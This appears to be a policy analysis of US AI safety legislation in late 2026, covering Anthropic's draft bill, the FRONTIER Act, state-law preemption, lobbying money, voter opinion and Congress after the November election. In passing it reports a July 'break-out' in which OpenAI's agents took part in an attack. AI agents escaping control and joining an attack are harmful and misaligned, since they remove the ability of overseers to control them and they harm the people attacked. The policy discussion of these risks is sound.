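Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. No other federal agency could suspend a model. This would give developers the fair process that Anthropic said it had lacked in June, but officials may not have time for a court hearing.

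Amodei's plan at the end of November went further than this draft. It included outside testing, resident evaluators and government power to block risky training, as well as risk assessments and a possible wait before a new model helps to build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause. Shifting the emphasis from release to training makes sense if AI systems are speeding up AI research, because most of the danger could then arise before any customer sees a model, but officials would have to judge a model that does not yet exist.

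The Senate also has a draft bill that would make AI companies owe the public a duty of care, allow the federal government to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### Where companies and safety advocates agree

Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both the large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits. In September, for example, OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits, the first time it had supported such a federal mandate, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It did not endorse the whole bill. The office of Rep. George Whitesides announced that Google and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety had both endorsed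 a separate bill on sharing information about AI threats.

The agreement weakens once the details become burdensome. OpenAI's blueprint calls for companies to report incidents "involving deployed models". Most of the agents in the July attack ran on an unreleased model, so a rule with that wording might have missed much of it. The FRONTIER Act covers incidents with unreleased models. OpenAI published its blueprint before the attack and has since asked California to strengthen its law, so it may now accept a wider definition.

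Companies and many safety groups also disagree about preemption. OpenAI wants federal law to preempt state frontier safety laws. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the floor set by state laws into "a federal ceiling", as quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The hardest question is whether to slow development down. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed its agents' part in the attack, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development. The letter matters because its signatories can see things inside the companies that legislators cannot. It did not commit their employers to anything, but in September Amodei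 called for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call.

Measuring the speed of automated AI research is less controversial than limiting it. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks CAISI to treat such measurement as urgent. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, by California Democrat George Whitesides and North Carolina Republican Pat Harrigan, would have the government track how well frontier systems can do AI research by themselves. Measurement probably has wide appeal because it commits nobody to a slowdown, but a government that wanted to slow development would need the figures first.

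Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The charge is premature by Wei and colleagues' definition, which requires a policy that harms the public, because no policy has yet resulted. A compulsory wait before using a stronger model would also heavily burden the company with the best model, which in late 2026 was often Anthropic. Sacks's charge is stronger against Anthropic's draft bill, which would override some state laws and stop every agency except Commerce from suspending a model. Anthropic, which had lost two models to a government order five months earlier, would benefit from both provisions, as would its competitors.

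### Money, voters and incidents

Weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium, investors and executives launched a $100 million super PAC, a group that can spend without limit on elections but cannot give money to candidates. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* lists the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the super PAC's main backers. Its leaders are two veterans of Fairshake, which spent heavily to defeat critics of cryptocurrency. Meta set up a separate super PAC in California. Safety groups also advertise. In June 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation ran a campaign in Massachusetts that urged Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

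This spending did not secure preemption. Baumgartner and colleagues found a bias towards existing policy, which worked against the industry here because states were free to legislate and companies needed a new law to stop them. CCIA also failed to stop a broad AI law in Connecticut, which Governor Ned Lamont signed in 2026 despite the group's request for a veto. Money may have done more to keep federal bills from reaching a vote, but the slow committee process would have delayed those bills anyway.

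Public opinion favours regulation. In an Annenberg survey early in 2026, cited by Hendrix, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. This is a weak mandate for frontier safety in particular, since a voter angry about a data centre's electricity use may have no view on audits. But public opinion does make it harder for members of Congress to defend a law that mainly cancels state protections.

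Bullock dates a "remarkable shift" in Washington to the announcement of Mythos Preview in April, after months in which the White House had dismissed AI's national security risks. Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act used the break-out that OpenAI announced in July to argue for a bill they had almost finished. The bill's main duties were already in the June draft, and its text is dated 22 July, one day after the announcement. When the bill appeared a day later, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and cosponsor, cited the break-out as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

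Other bills respond more directly to the attack. *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* (MacKenzie) describes one by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran that would require developers to be able to shut down their models and would let the government order a shutdown. The Republican Morgan Luttrell's ROOT CAUSE Act would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those involving AI. No one would face liability based on its findings, which would remove one reason for companies to withhold information. In September, Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. That month, IAPP still thought Congress was unlikely to pass an AI safety law before the election.

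### The new majority

Democrats won at least 259 House seats on 3 November, to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", under which federal law would displace only weaker state laws. According to a Politico report summarised by Lau and colleagues, the new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

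The election is the most likely reason for the timing. Safety groups and state lawmakers had been making the same objections to preemption since June, and Trahan had already narrowed it once in response. But after the November election, Democrats no longer needed Republican votes to pass a bill in the next House. Floor preemption also removes much of the bill's benefit to the industry, because developers would have to follow both the federal rules and any stricter ones in California. Trade groups that liked the June draft may therefore turn against this one.

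Even if every Democrat voted for the bill, Trahan would still need four Republicans in the Senate to end debate, and about 31 in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto by Trump. Trump has demanded "one Federal Standard", which a floor would not provide. The sponsors will also have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress.

Democrats also have to decide which committees will handle AI. A select committee, a temporary panel for a single subject, could gather scarce technical staff and question a company about chips, cyberattacks and model safety together. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, declined in October to rule one out. In November Semafor reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select committee to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers but lost the Democratic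 leadership election on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position.

Their resistance is partly about status, but they also have practical reasons. Energy and Commerce has experienced staff and already has the FRONTIER Act before it, and House select committees often cannot send legislation to the floor themselves. A panel limited to investigating might still be useful if the House gave it subpoena power. It could, for example, demand the internal OpenAI emails that METR's investigators had no power to obtain.
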